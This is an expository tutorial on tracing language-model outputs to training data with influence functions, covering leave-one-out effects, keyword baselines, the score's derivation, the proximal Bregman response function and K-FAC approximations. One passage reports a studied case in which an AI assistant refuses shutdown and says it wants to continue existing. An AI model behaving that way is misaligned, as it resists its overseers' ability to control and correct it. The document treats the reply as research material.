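# Tracing model behaviour to training data with influence functions, and testing the result

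## What it means to trace a model's output to its training data

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output or behaviour of a machine-learning model. A large language model continues a text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and its training examples are passages of text. Influence functions are a family of attribution methods from statistics that estimate how a trained model's output would change if its makers had added a particular example to the training data, removed it, or given it more weight.

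The running example is a question from school mathematics: what is the slope of the line that joins (79, 47) and (80, 25)? Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put this question to a Cohere model and told it to think step by step. The model replied with a numbered list that began with the coordinates of each point and then the difference between the x-coordinates. (The correct slope is −22, since the line drops by 22 as x rises by 1.) Tracing this reply to the training data means finding which documents made it likely.

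When a model calculates the slope of a line, it may be recalling the necessary sums, such as 25 − 47 = −22, from its training data, much as it has to recall the height of Mount Everest. Or it may have learned a method from many pages that compute the slopes of other lines, and be applying that method to new numbers. Knowledge of such a method is called procedural knowledge. In a post about their project, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues say the project began with a suspicion that models retrieve their reasoning steps. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) raise the same issue about models that solve programming problems or beg a user not to shut them down. They point out that the output alone cannot settle it, because any particular output is compatible with anything from plain memorisation to creative problem solving.

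Developers traditionally rule out memorisation by keeping test questions out of the training set. They can no longer guarantee this with trillions of tokens of training text, and filters that look for exact matches miss reworded copies of the questions. Researchers are therefore interested in examining the training data directly.

### The vocabulary

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and training sets their values. The Cohere model in the example has seven billion of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. Ruis and colleagues scored only pretraining data, so if the model acquired its habit of answering in numbered steps during fine-tuning, their rankings cannot show where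 the habit came from.

In this literature, a document is one training example that receives a score, usually a fixed-length passage rather than a whole book or web page. Ruis and colleagues used five million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens. A query is the prompt plus the completion being traced, so the slope query includes the model's entire reply, even if that reply is incorrect. In one pair of slope completions that Ruis and colleagues show, both of their models get the sign wrong, and the scores then concern the origin of the incorrect reply.

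The model gives each reply a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are very small, so researchers take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They measure this log-probability in nats, and a reply that gains one nat becomes about 2.7 times as likely. The loss on a text is its log-probability with the sign reversed, often averaged over tokens. A low loss means the model predicts the text well.

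The gradient of the loss on a document gives, for every parameter, how fast that loss would rise or fall if the parameter moved slightly. It shows the direction in which training on the document pushes the model. How far the model moves also depends on the curvature of the total training loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters leave their trained values. The same push moves the model only a little in directions where the total loss rises steeply, and much further in directions where it hardly changes.

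An influence score estimates one training document's effect on one query. A positive score means the document makes the query's completion more likely, and a negative score means it makes the completion less likely.

### The leave-one-out effect

What the score tries to estimate has a simple definition. Train the model on the full corpus $D$ and record the log-probability of the reply. Take out one document $z$, train the model again from the start, and record the log-probability of the same reply. The leave-one-out effect is the difference:

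$$\text{LOO}(z) = \log p_{D}(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p_{D \setminus z}(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If retraining the model without a certain geometry page lowers the log-probability of the slope reply by half a nat, that page contributed half a nat. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) starts from this counterfactual but calls retraining for every removed point "prohibitively slow". For a language model, testing each document this way takes a full training run, so the five million documents in the slope study would need five million pretraining runs. Those documents are only a sample, six examples from each training batch.

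Retraining once per document would not be enough either. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the randomness of training among the obstacles to checking attributions by retraining. Two runs on identical data can end with different parameters because the starting values and the order of the examples vary. A passage of 512 tokens among billions will usually change the model's reply less than this randomness does, so measuring its effect would require averaging over many runs with the passage and many without it.

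Researchers estimate a training example's effect on a model's output from a single trained model, using a tool that statisticians built for another purpose. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, examined what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which measures how fast an estimate changes as a small amount of data at some value is added to the sample. This helps statisticians choose robust estimators, which no single observation can upset. For example, one extreme observation can move the mean of a sample arbitrarily far but barely moves the median, and the influence curve describes this difference exactly. Koh and Liang applied the idea to neural networks, together with a result that the statisticians Cook and Weisberg published in 1982, to find the training points that had changed a given prediction most.

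Influence functions can be checked directly on models small enough to retrain. Using a simple classifier of handwritten digits, researchers removed influential training images one at a time, retrained the model, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the real ones. This result does not automatically carry over to large networks. When Grosse and colleagues extended the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, they warned at the outset that earlier work had found influence functions for neural networks to be a poor match for the effects of retraining without a given example.

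### Why a search for similar text is not enough

There is a much cheaper idea, which is to search the corpus for passages that resemble the query. The standard tool is BM25, a keyword score from information retrieval that many search engines have used. It goes through the words $w$ of the query and adds up credit for each one that occurs in the document. For documents of equal length the score is

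$$\text{BM25} = \sum_{w} \text{idf}(w) \cdot \frac{f(w)\,(k+1)}{f(w)+k}$$

where $f(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $k$ is a constant, commonly between 1.2 and 2, and $\text{idf}(w)$ is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the corpus. (The full version also corrects for differences in length.) The word "the" earns next to nothing, "slope" a good deal, and "79" perhaps more. Repetition pays less and less: with $k = 1.5$, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two by about 1.4, ten by about 2.2, and no number of occurrences by more than 2.5. Word order plays no part at all.

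BM25 scores a document only by the words it shares with the query. If the query asks for the slope of a line through two points, a ski report that mentions a slope, a line and some points scores for all three words. A British textbook that teaches the same calculation but calls the slope a "gradient" gets no credit for "slope", although the model may have learned more from it.

A better similarity measure would find the textbook, but it would still ignore what training does with a document. Koh and Liang show this with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Choosing the training images nearest to a test image ignores how well the model already predicts each training image, even though an image it confidently gets right has almost no influence. It also ignores curvature, which they describe as the "resistance" of the remaining data. In one case, a 7 in the training set makes the model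 *less* sure that another 7 is a 7, because the model treats the two images as very different, and pixel similarity doesn't reveal this harmful effect.

Something similar happens with text. One document in the data studied by Ruis and colleagues contains 4 + 5 = 9, the sum needed for a step in an arithmetic query. A keyword search for the sum finds the document, but it ranks 2,140th by estimated influence on that query. Because this rank is an estimate and not a retraining result, it cannot prove that the document contributed little, but it does show how much rankings by keyword match and by estimated influence can differ.

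Word overlap is still a serious rival to influence functions, because text that shares words with a query often taught the model something about it. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares influence functions with BM25, which ranks text by word overlap, on grammatical patterns and facts where the experimenters knew which training sentences were responsible. BM25 recovered those sentences perfectly for one pattern, the use of words like "herself", where the influence methods reached only 30 per cent. For most of the other patterns, BM25 did worse than the best influence method. Researchers use BM25 as a baseline because an attribution method that cannot beat it adds computation without improving the results. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, compares 60,000 sentences chosen by influence with 60,000 chosen by BM25.

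### The surface-similarity explanation

A related worry is that a document may have a high influence score for a query because it shares the query's wording, numbers, format or topic, rather than because it contains the reasoning or knowledge that interests the researcher. We call this the surface-similarity explanation.

A training document may score highly for the slope reply even if it has nothing to do with slopes. The reply's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, and only a few of them express the subtraction and division. The rest are headings, list numbers, copied coordinates and stock phrases such as "we can use the following steps". A document that makes the model better at numbered lists, perhaps a recipe, raises the total just as a document about slopes does.

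The scores would still be correct, because the recipe would have made the reply more likely, and leave-one-out retraining would confirm this. But the high score would not indicate how the model learnt to find slopes.

There is evidence that surface overlap dominates influence scores in some models. Grosse and colleagues studied a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model of 810 million parameters, the most influential passages included a news item about a coalition government that had no right "to continue existing". For a model of 52 billion parameters, they included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same work, gives a similar example using a mathematical word problem. The small model's top passage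 shares the word "clip" with the query and is otherwise unrelated, while the large model's top passage explains the reasoning for a similar problem. Size evidently helps, but a passage that explains a similar problem is also likely to share its layout and vocabulary, so a reader cannot tell from the passage whether its score comes from the reasoning or from these surface features. Ruis and colleagues tried to separate the two with control prompts, which imitate the look of a question without requiring the reasoning.

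### Three claims that people rest on attributions

In the study by Ruis and colleagues, several pages with JavaScript code for computing the slope between two points came near the top of the ranking for slope queries. People draw conclusions of very different strength from a finding like this.

The most modest claim is that a particular reply would have been less likely without a particular training document. The proper test is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the reply's probability when the model is retrained without that document. Where retraining is too expensive, experimenters can instead build a corpus in which they know which passages are responsible, and check whether those passages receive high influence scores.

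A much bolder conclusion is that the model generalises in a certain way, here by learning procedures from worked examples and code. Even a perfectly accurate ranking would not establish this, because the JavaScript page might rank highly because of its format. Supporting the claim requires comparisons across many queries, including some that look similar but do not require the reasoning. Ruis and colleagues defend the claim but describe their case for it as "evidence, and not proof". They also concede that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens might have missed rare documents on which the model relies heavily, though they think this unlikely.

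Influence scores do not directly show whether removing pages of this kind would make the model worse at slopes, yet anyone who hopes to change a model's behaviour by filtering its training data needs that to be true. The scores estimate the effect of removing a single document. If thousands of pages teach the same method, removing any one of them may have almost no effect because the others make up for its absence, while removing them all would destroy the skill. Ruis and colleagues note that removing several documents can have effects that the individual scores do not capture. Their scores also track the log-probability of one particular reply, which changes smoothly and can fall by a whole nat while the model still answers correctly. Testing whether the behaviour changes requires removing the whole set and retraining the model. Ruis and colleagues did this with fine-tuning sets of several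 thousand examples, because the same experiment on pretraining data required too much compute.

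## The influence score and what it estimates

Influence functions estimate how removing a document from the training data would change a model, without retraining it. They use calculus to compute, from the trained model alone, the rate at which the model would change if the document's weight in the training loss rose or fell slightly. Multiplying this rate by the document's full weight gives a prediction of the effect of removing it.

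### Deriving the score

Training on $N$ documents looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

where $\ell(z_i, \theta)$ is the loss on document $z_i$. The derivation assumes that $J$ has a single minimum, $\theta^*$, and that training reaches it. Now put a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ on one document $z$:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell(z, \theta)$$

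Every document already has weight $1/N$ in the average, so setting $\varepsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of $z$, and setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ amounts to deleting it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this remains true as $\varepsilon$ changes:

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Since the left side is always zero, its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero as well. Taking that derivative and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

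$$H\, \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes the curvature of the training loss. The step relies on the implicit function theorem, which guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly as $\varepsilon$ changes if the loss is smooth and $H$ has an inverse.

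The minus sign appears because extra weight on a document moves the parameters against its gradient, which lowers its loss. The inverse Hessian corrects this move for curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The gradients are (1, 1) for a query, (10, 0) for document A and (0, 1) for document B. The dot product with the query is 10 for A and 1 for B. Dividing each term by the curvature changes these to 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Document A has the larger gradient but moves the parameters less, because the loss on the rest of the corpus rises steeply when the first parameter changes.

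The last step goes from the parameters to the query. Let $\ell(q, \theta)$ be the query's loss, which is $-\log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt})$. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate $\nabla \ell(q)^{\top} \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}$, with every gradient taken at $\theta^*$. The influence score is this rate with its sign reversed:

$$\text{score}(z, q) = \nabla \ell(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

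The reversal gives a positive score to documents that make the completion more likely. The predicted leave-one-out effect is the score divided by $N$. Grosse and colleagues interpret a value of 1 as a gain of one nat from adding a copy of the document, so their reported values must already include the factor $1/N$. They rarely find values above 0.1.

Papers differ in the sign of the influence score. Koh and Liang measure how the query's loss changes when a training point gets extra weight, so helpful points have negative scores; *Under the Influence* notes this reversal in a footnote. Grosse and colleagues keep the minus sign in the formula but differentiate the query's log-probability instead of its loss, so helpful points have positive scores. Ruis and colleagues also keep the minus sign but name the cross-entropy loss as the query function. Taken literally, their formula would give helpful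 documents negative scores, but they interpret a positive score as a rise in log-probability, so their rankings run in the same direction as those of Grosse and colleagues.

### A worked example

The smallest possible model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6. The loss on a data point $x$ is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta^* = 3$. The Hessian is the second derivative of the average loss, which is 1, so it doesn't affect the calculation.

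The query has a target of 4. At the trained value of 3, its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(3-4)^2 = 0.5$ and its gradient is $3 - 4 = -1$. The data point 6 has a gradient of $3 - 6 = -3$, so its score is $(-1) \times 1 \times (-3) = 3$. The score is positive because the 6 moves the mean towards 4.

Removing the 6 corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/4$. The derivative $d\theta^*/d\varepsilon$ is 3, so the mean should fall by 0.75, from 3 to 2.25, and the query's loss should rise by 0.75. Retraining without the 6 gives the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. The query's loss is then $\frac{1}{2}(2-4)^2 = 2$, a rise of 1.5. The estimate correctly predicts that the loss rises, but the predicted rise is only half the actual one.

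| Point removed | Gradient | Score | Predicted change in query loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.50 |

The scores still rank all four points correctly. The error for the 6 has two sources. Removing the 6 also removes a quarter of the training loss's curvature, so the mean falls by 1 instead of the predicted 0.75. The query's loss is also curved, so the straight-line prediction misses the extra rise as the mean moves further from 4.

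Both errors shrink as the data set grows. With a thousand copies of each number, removing one 6 moves the mean by only 0.00075, and the predicted rise in the query's loss is within 0.1 per cent of the true rise. Language model training violates the assumptions behind the formula, so even a corpus of millions of documents does not make the prediction for any one of them almost exact.

### What goes wrong in neural networks

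Grosse and colleagues warned about the poor match between influence scores and retraining. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) reports that Basu and colleagues found this mismatch when they tested networks of various depths and widths.

One problem is that large networks have many equally good minima. Suppose the mean in the example is the sum of two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Every pair with $a + b = 3$ fits equally well, so the loss is flat along that line and the Hessian is singular, meaning it has no inverse. When a document gains weight, there is then no unique point to which the minimum moves.

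Developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save computation and avoid overfitting. The loss can then curve downwards in some directions and upwards in others, which makes the Hessian indefinite. Its inverse may still exist, but dividing by a negative curvature reverses the predicted parameter change in that direction. The derivation also assumes that the gradient is zero, which is no longer true. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal activations, therefore treats the classical score as undefined for modern networks.

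Practitioners deal with this by damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction and so replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$. Without damping, the formula multiplies any push along a direction with curvature 0.001 by 1,000, so one nearly flat direction can dominate the score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it multiplies the push by about 10. Along a steep direction with curvature 100, the same damping changes almost nothing. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature.

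Damping only removes negative curvature if $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh it. Researchers therefore also replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and leaves out the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. For the loss that language models use, $G$ never has negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. ($G$ is still far too large to compute directly for a language model, and EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues use, is a way of approximating it.) The score becomes

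$$\text{score}(z, q) = \nabla \ell(q)^{\top}\, (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

### The proximal Bregman response function

These repairs make the formula computable, but the original derivation no longer explains what it computes. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out to identify the quantity that the repaired score does estimate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. The PBRF is the set of parameters that solves a new minimisation problem:

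$$\theta^s(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \varepsilon\, \ell(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

Here $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the model's output on training input $x_i$. The middle term is the change in the document's weight, as before. The last term penalises moving the parameters away from their values at the end of training, and the damping $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

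The first term replaces the training loss. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs have moved from the old ones:

$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y - y^s)$$

The Bregman divergence is the loss at the new output minus the value predicted by a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For half the squared error this simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}(y - y^s)^2$, which doesn't depend on the correct answer. For a language model's loss, minimising this term has the same effect as training the model on its own old predictions instead of the real next tokens.

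The divergence and the parameter penalty are never negative, and both are zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ is the minimum when $\varepsilon = 0$, even if training was nowhere near finished. The implicit function theorem therefore applies there. The curvature left out of $G$ has no effect because the divergence has zero slope at the old outputs. As $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero, the minimum shifts at the rate $-(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$, which is exactly the expression in the repaired score. *Steering by Influence* describes the score as an exact influence on a different object.

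### How far the score is from retraining

Bae and colleagues divide the discrepancy between an influence estimate and the result of leave-one-out retraining into five parts. They call the first three "gaps" because these come from estimating a different quantity from the one retraining measures, and they call the last two "errors".

The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of removing a training example and retraining from the original random parameters (a cold start) and those of removing it and continuing from the trained parameters (a warm start). For example, suppose a model has two parameters that both start at 0. One training example is fit perfectly when $a = 1$ and another when $b = 1$, and training reaches both values. If the second example is removed, $b$ stays at 0 after a cold start and at 1 after a warm start, because no remaining example affects it. The influence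 score matches the warm-start result. The trained model fits the second example perfectly, so that example's gradient is zero and its score is zero for every query, even though the model would not have learned $b = 1$ without it.

The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters closer to $\theta^s$ than retraining would.

The non-convergence gap appears when training stops early. For example, training on 1, 2, 3 and 6 might stop when the estimate is 2.5, before it reaches 3. Continuing without the 6 lowers the estimate to 2, a fall of 0.5. But continuing with all four numbers would have raised it to 3, so the 6 makes a difference of 1, and the rise from longer training cancels half of it. The PBRF with negligible damping moves the estimate from 2.5 to about 1.33, a fall of 1.17, and the influence formula predicts a fall of 0.875. Both are closer to the real difference than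 the result of continued training. Bae and colleagues consider the influence estimate arguably more useful than retraining here, because anyone tracing an output wants the effect of the document, not of extra training.

The score has linearisation error because it is a straight-line approximation to the PBRF, as it was for the mean. It also has solver error because the usual algorithms only approximate the product with the inverse matrix.

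To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained each network, chose 20 training examples at random, and ran the whole sequence for each example, from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate. They changed one thing at a time and recorded how far the network's outputs on the training data moved. The table gives the average distances for some of their models. Distances in different rows are not comparable because the outputs have different scales.

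| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
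| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For logistic regression, which has a single minimum and is trained all the way to it, the score matches retraining. In the neural networks, the first three columns account for nearly all of the difference between the score and retraining. The transformer is the most relevant row for language models. It also has the largest share of linearisation and solver error, which together make up about 5 per cent of its total, compared with close to zero in the other networks. The linearisation error alone is about a sixth of the proximity gap. This transformer has only 256 hidden dimensions and was trained for ten passes over its text, so the proportions may be different in a model with billions of parameters.

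The mixture depends on the training set-up. In further tests on handwritten digits, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap and wider networks reduced the linearisation error. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, reduced all five components. Heavier damping made the arithmetic more accurate but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the training set sharply increased the linearisation error, so the score is least reliable for estimating the effect of removing many documents at once.

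Bae and colleagues also compared the predicted changes in test loss with the real ones. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and cold-start retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while the correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The low figures are imprecise, since 20 pairs of unrelated numbers will often produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. Even when the Pearson correlation is high, the ordering can be partly wrong, which matters to researchers who read the output as a ranking. For a network called LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52, which suggests that a few large effects accounted for most of the agreement.

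In another experiment, they controlled for the effect of longer training by continuing training once with all the data and once without the chosen example, then taking the difference between the results. In four small networks, influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single continued run. Much of the apparent failure of influence functions therefore came from comparing their estimates with a run that had trained for longer.

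### The question that the score answers

The influence score estimates how the log-probability of a reply would change if training put slightly more or less weight on a document, starting from the finished model and keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their current values. This is narrower than what people usually want to know, which is whether the model would have given its reply if the document had never been in the corpus.

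A page about slopes may have been crucial early in training, when the model first learned the method. If thousands of later pages reinforced the method, the finished model predicts the early page easily, so the page's gradient and score are small. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such events, including the formation of complex circuits and changes in how the model represents its inputs. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a document did not matter during training, while a high score is better evidence that the finished model is still sensitive to the document.

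Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as the new gold standard for testing influence methods, and conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question. Their evidence supports the claim of accuracy. But the score is by construction the first derivative of the PBRF, so agreement between the two only confirms that the linear approximation and the numerical solver work well. It doesn't show whether the PBRF is worth estimating. Grosse and colleagues, who validated their method against the PBRF, say they do not address how well it captures the training phenomena that interest them.

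Bae and colleagues tested the usefulness of the PBRF on mislabelled data. They gave random labels to a tenth of a set of handwritten digits and ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss. Someone who inspected the top 20 per cent of the PBRF ranking would find more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, and ranking by influence functions also worked much better than inspecting images at random. This is good evidence that the method finds unusual examples, but weaker evidence that it can trace a model's reply to the training documents that led the model to produce it, because in that case the document and the query are different texts.

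### What can serve as the query function

The derivation works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. For language models, researchers normally use the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. This is a sum over tokens, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so a document's score for a whole completion is the sum of its scores for each token. Researchers can also use the difference between the log-probabilities of two sentences, which gives an influence contrast, or the strength of a concept in the model's internal activations.

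Accuracy does not qualify because its gradient is zero at almost every setting of the parameters. A tiny change to the parameters there leaves the model's answer the same, so every document would score zero. At the few settings where the answer flips, accuracy jumps and has no gradient.

Ruis and colleagues are interested in accuracy but use the loss on the completion as a proxy for it. They knew of no earlier work showing that influence functions also predict the accuracy of generated text, so their retraining experiment on fine-tuning data also tested the proxy.

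### Normalised scores

Published scores are often not the raw product but the product divided by something, and the choice of divisor decides which comparisons make sense.

Ruis and colleagues divide each query's scores by the information content of its completion, $-\log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt})$, in nats. Long replies usually contain more nats than short ones, so without this step a long chain of reasoning might seem to depend more on every document just because it has more tokens to influence. If a document raises the log-probability of a 20-nat reply by 0.2 and of a 5-nat reply by 0.1, the normalised scores are 0.01 and 0.02, which reverses the order. All documents for one query share the same divisor, so the division changes neither their ranking nor the correlation between the scores of two queries. It changes only comparisons of size between queries, and these become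 unstable for replies the model is nearly sure of. A reply with probability 0.9 contains about 0.1 nats, so dividing by this amount makes its scores almost ten times larger.

Dividing the score by the length of the document's gradient changes the ranking. Ruis and colleagues do this before reading the top documents, to filter out some of the noise, because a document with a very large gradient can score highly for many queries it has little to do with. The drawback is that the divided score no longer predicts the effect of removing a document. In the example of the mean, the gradients of 1, 2 and 6 have lengths 2, 1 and 3, so their scores of −2, −1 and 3 become −1, −1 and 1. The score for the point 3 becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The new scores still show which way each of the other points pulls the mean, but not that removing the 6 would matter most.

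*Under the Influence* goes further and scales the curvature-corrected gradients of both the document and the query to unit length. Each score is then the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and lies between −1 and 1. This stops a few outliers from dominating the results, and suits a study that only tests whether the responsible sentences rank near the top. However, a cosine does not convert into a number of nats, and a document that barely affects the model can receive the same score as one that affects it a great deal if their gradients point in the same direction.

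## Computing influence for language models

The influence score combines a query's gradient, a document's gradient and the inverse of a curvature matrix. The matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters, which makes it impossible to store for a language model. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 18 petabytes, and a large model has dozens of such layers.

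Every practical method replaces this block with something smaller. K-FAC, the most common replacement in language-model studies, approximates the block with two matrices, one of 4,096 × 4,096 entries and one of 16,384 × 16,384, or about 285 million entries in total.

### Leaving the curvature out

The cheapest option is to ignore curvature altogether. Gradient similarity scores a document by the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient, or by the cosine of the angle between them. One step of gradient descent on document $z$, with step size $\eta$, moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell(z)$ and so lowers the query's loss by about $\eta\, \nabla \ell(q)^{\top} \nabla \ell(z)$. A method called TracIn adds up these one-step effects over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

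$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(q, \theta_t)^{\top} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ are the parameters and the step size at checkpoint $t$. With only the final checkpoint, the sum has a single term and TracIn amounts to gradient similarity. Both methods need to store only gradients and checkpoints, but they don't account for how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

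*Steering by Influence* points out that the full influence score turns into gradient similarity when the damping is very heavy. In the two-parameter model with curvatures of 100 and 1, document A scored 0.1 and document B scored 1. With damping of 10,000, the scores become about 0.00099 and 0.00010, so document A ranks first, as it did before the curvature correction.

A poor curvature estimate can make influence scores little different from gradient similarity. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, estimated curvature from the gradients of a group of examples. These gradients were almost perpendicular, so each example covered only its own direction and most directions remained uncovered. The curvature correction barely changed the direction of the query's gradient, with an alignment of 0.987 between the original and corrected gradients, where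 1 means no change. The resulting scores were therefore close to rescaled gradient similarity.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The score needs only the product of the inverse matrix with a gradient, so it is possible to compute that product without ever writing the matrix down. Koh and Liang used an iterative algorithm called LiSSA for this. To multiply a gradient $v$ by the inverse, LiSSA starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

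$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde{G} + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde{G}$ is an estimate of the curvature from a small batch of data and $\alpha$ is a step size. After enough repetitions, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(G + \lambda I)^{-1} v$. The step size must be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow in the flat ones. If the damped curvature ranges from 0.1 to 100, $\alpha$ can be at most about 0.01, and the error in the flattest direction shrinks by only 0.1 per cent per step. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 steps. Each step costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and the whole procedure starts again for every query.

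K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, instead builds a compact model of the curvature once and reuses it for all queries. EK-FAC adds a correction to the eigenvalues. For one layer, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of documents. At each token, record the layer's inputs $a$ (4,096 numbers in the example) and the gradient $s$ with respect to its outputs (16,384 numbers). The gradient for the weights is the outer product $s a^{\top}$, which multiplies every number in $s$ by every number in $a$.
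2. Average $a a^{\top}$ over the tokens to get the activation covariance $A$, and average $s s^{\top}$ to get the gradient covariance $S$. K-FAC approximates the layer's curvature block by the Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, which contains every product of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $S$.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, defines a direction in the space of the layer's weights.
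4. Assign a curvature to each of these directions. K-FAC uses the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC goes through the data again and measures the average squared component of the weight gradient along that direction.
5. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, rotate the gradient into these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotate back.

If $V$ is the gradient arranged as a matrix of the same shape as the layer's weights, the last step is

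$$V \;\mapsto\; Q_S \left[\, \frac{Q_S^{\top} V Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda} \,\right] Q_A^{\top}$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors, $\Lambda$ holds the curvatures from step 4, and the division is entry by entry.

The gradients in step 1 differ from the training gradients only in that they use a token drawn at random from the model's own predictions instead of the real next token in the document. For a language model's usual loss, the average of these gradients' outer products equals the Gauss–Newton Hessian. Grosse and colleagues warn that using the real tokens gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, with less favourable properties. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* used an empirical Fisher to obtain its alignment of 0.987.

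K-FAC treats different layers as independent, so it ignores how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another. Within each layer, it also treats the inputs as independent of the output gradients. Suppose a layer has one input $a$ and one output with gradient $s$, and that $a^2$ and $s^2$ are each 4 for half of the tokens and 0 for the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2 s^2$, which is 8 if the large values occur on the same tokens and 0 if they never do. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$, which gives 4 in both cases.

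EK-FAC would be right in both cases because it measures the curvature directly. In a larger layer, it corrects the curvature along each direction but keeps K-FAC's directions, which may be wrong.

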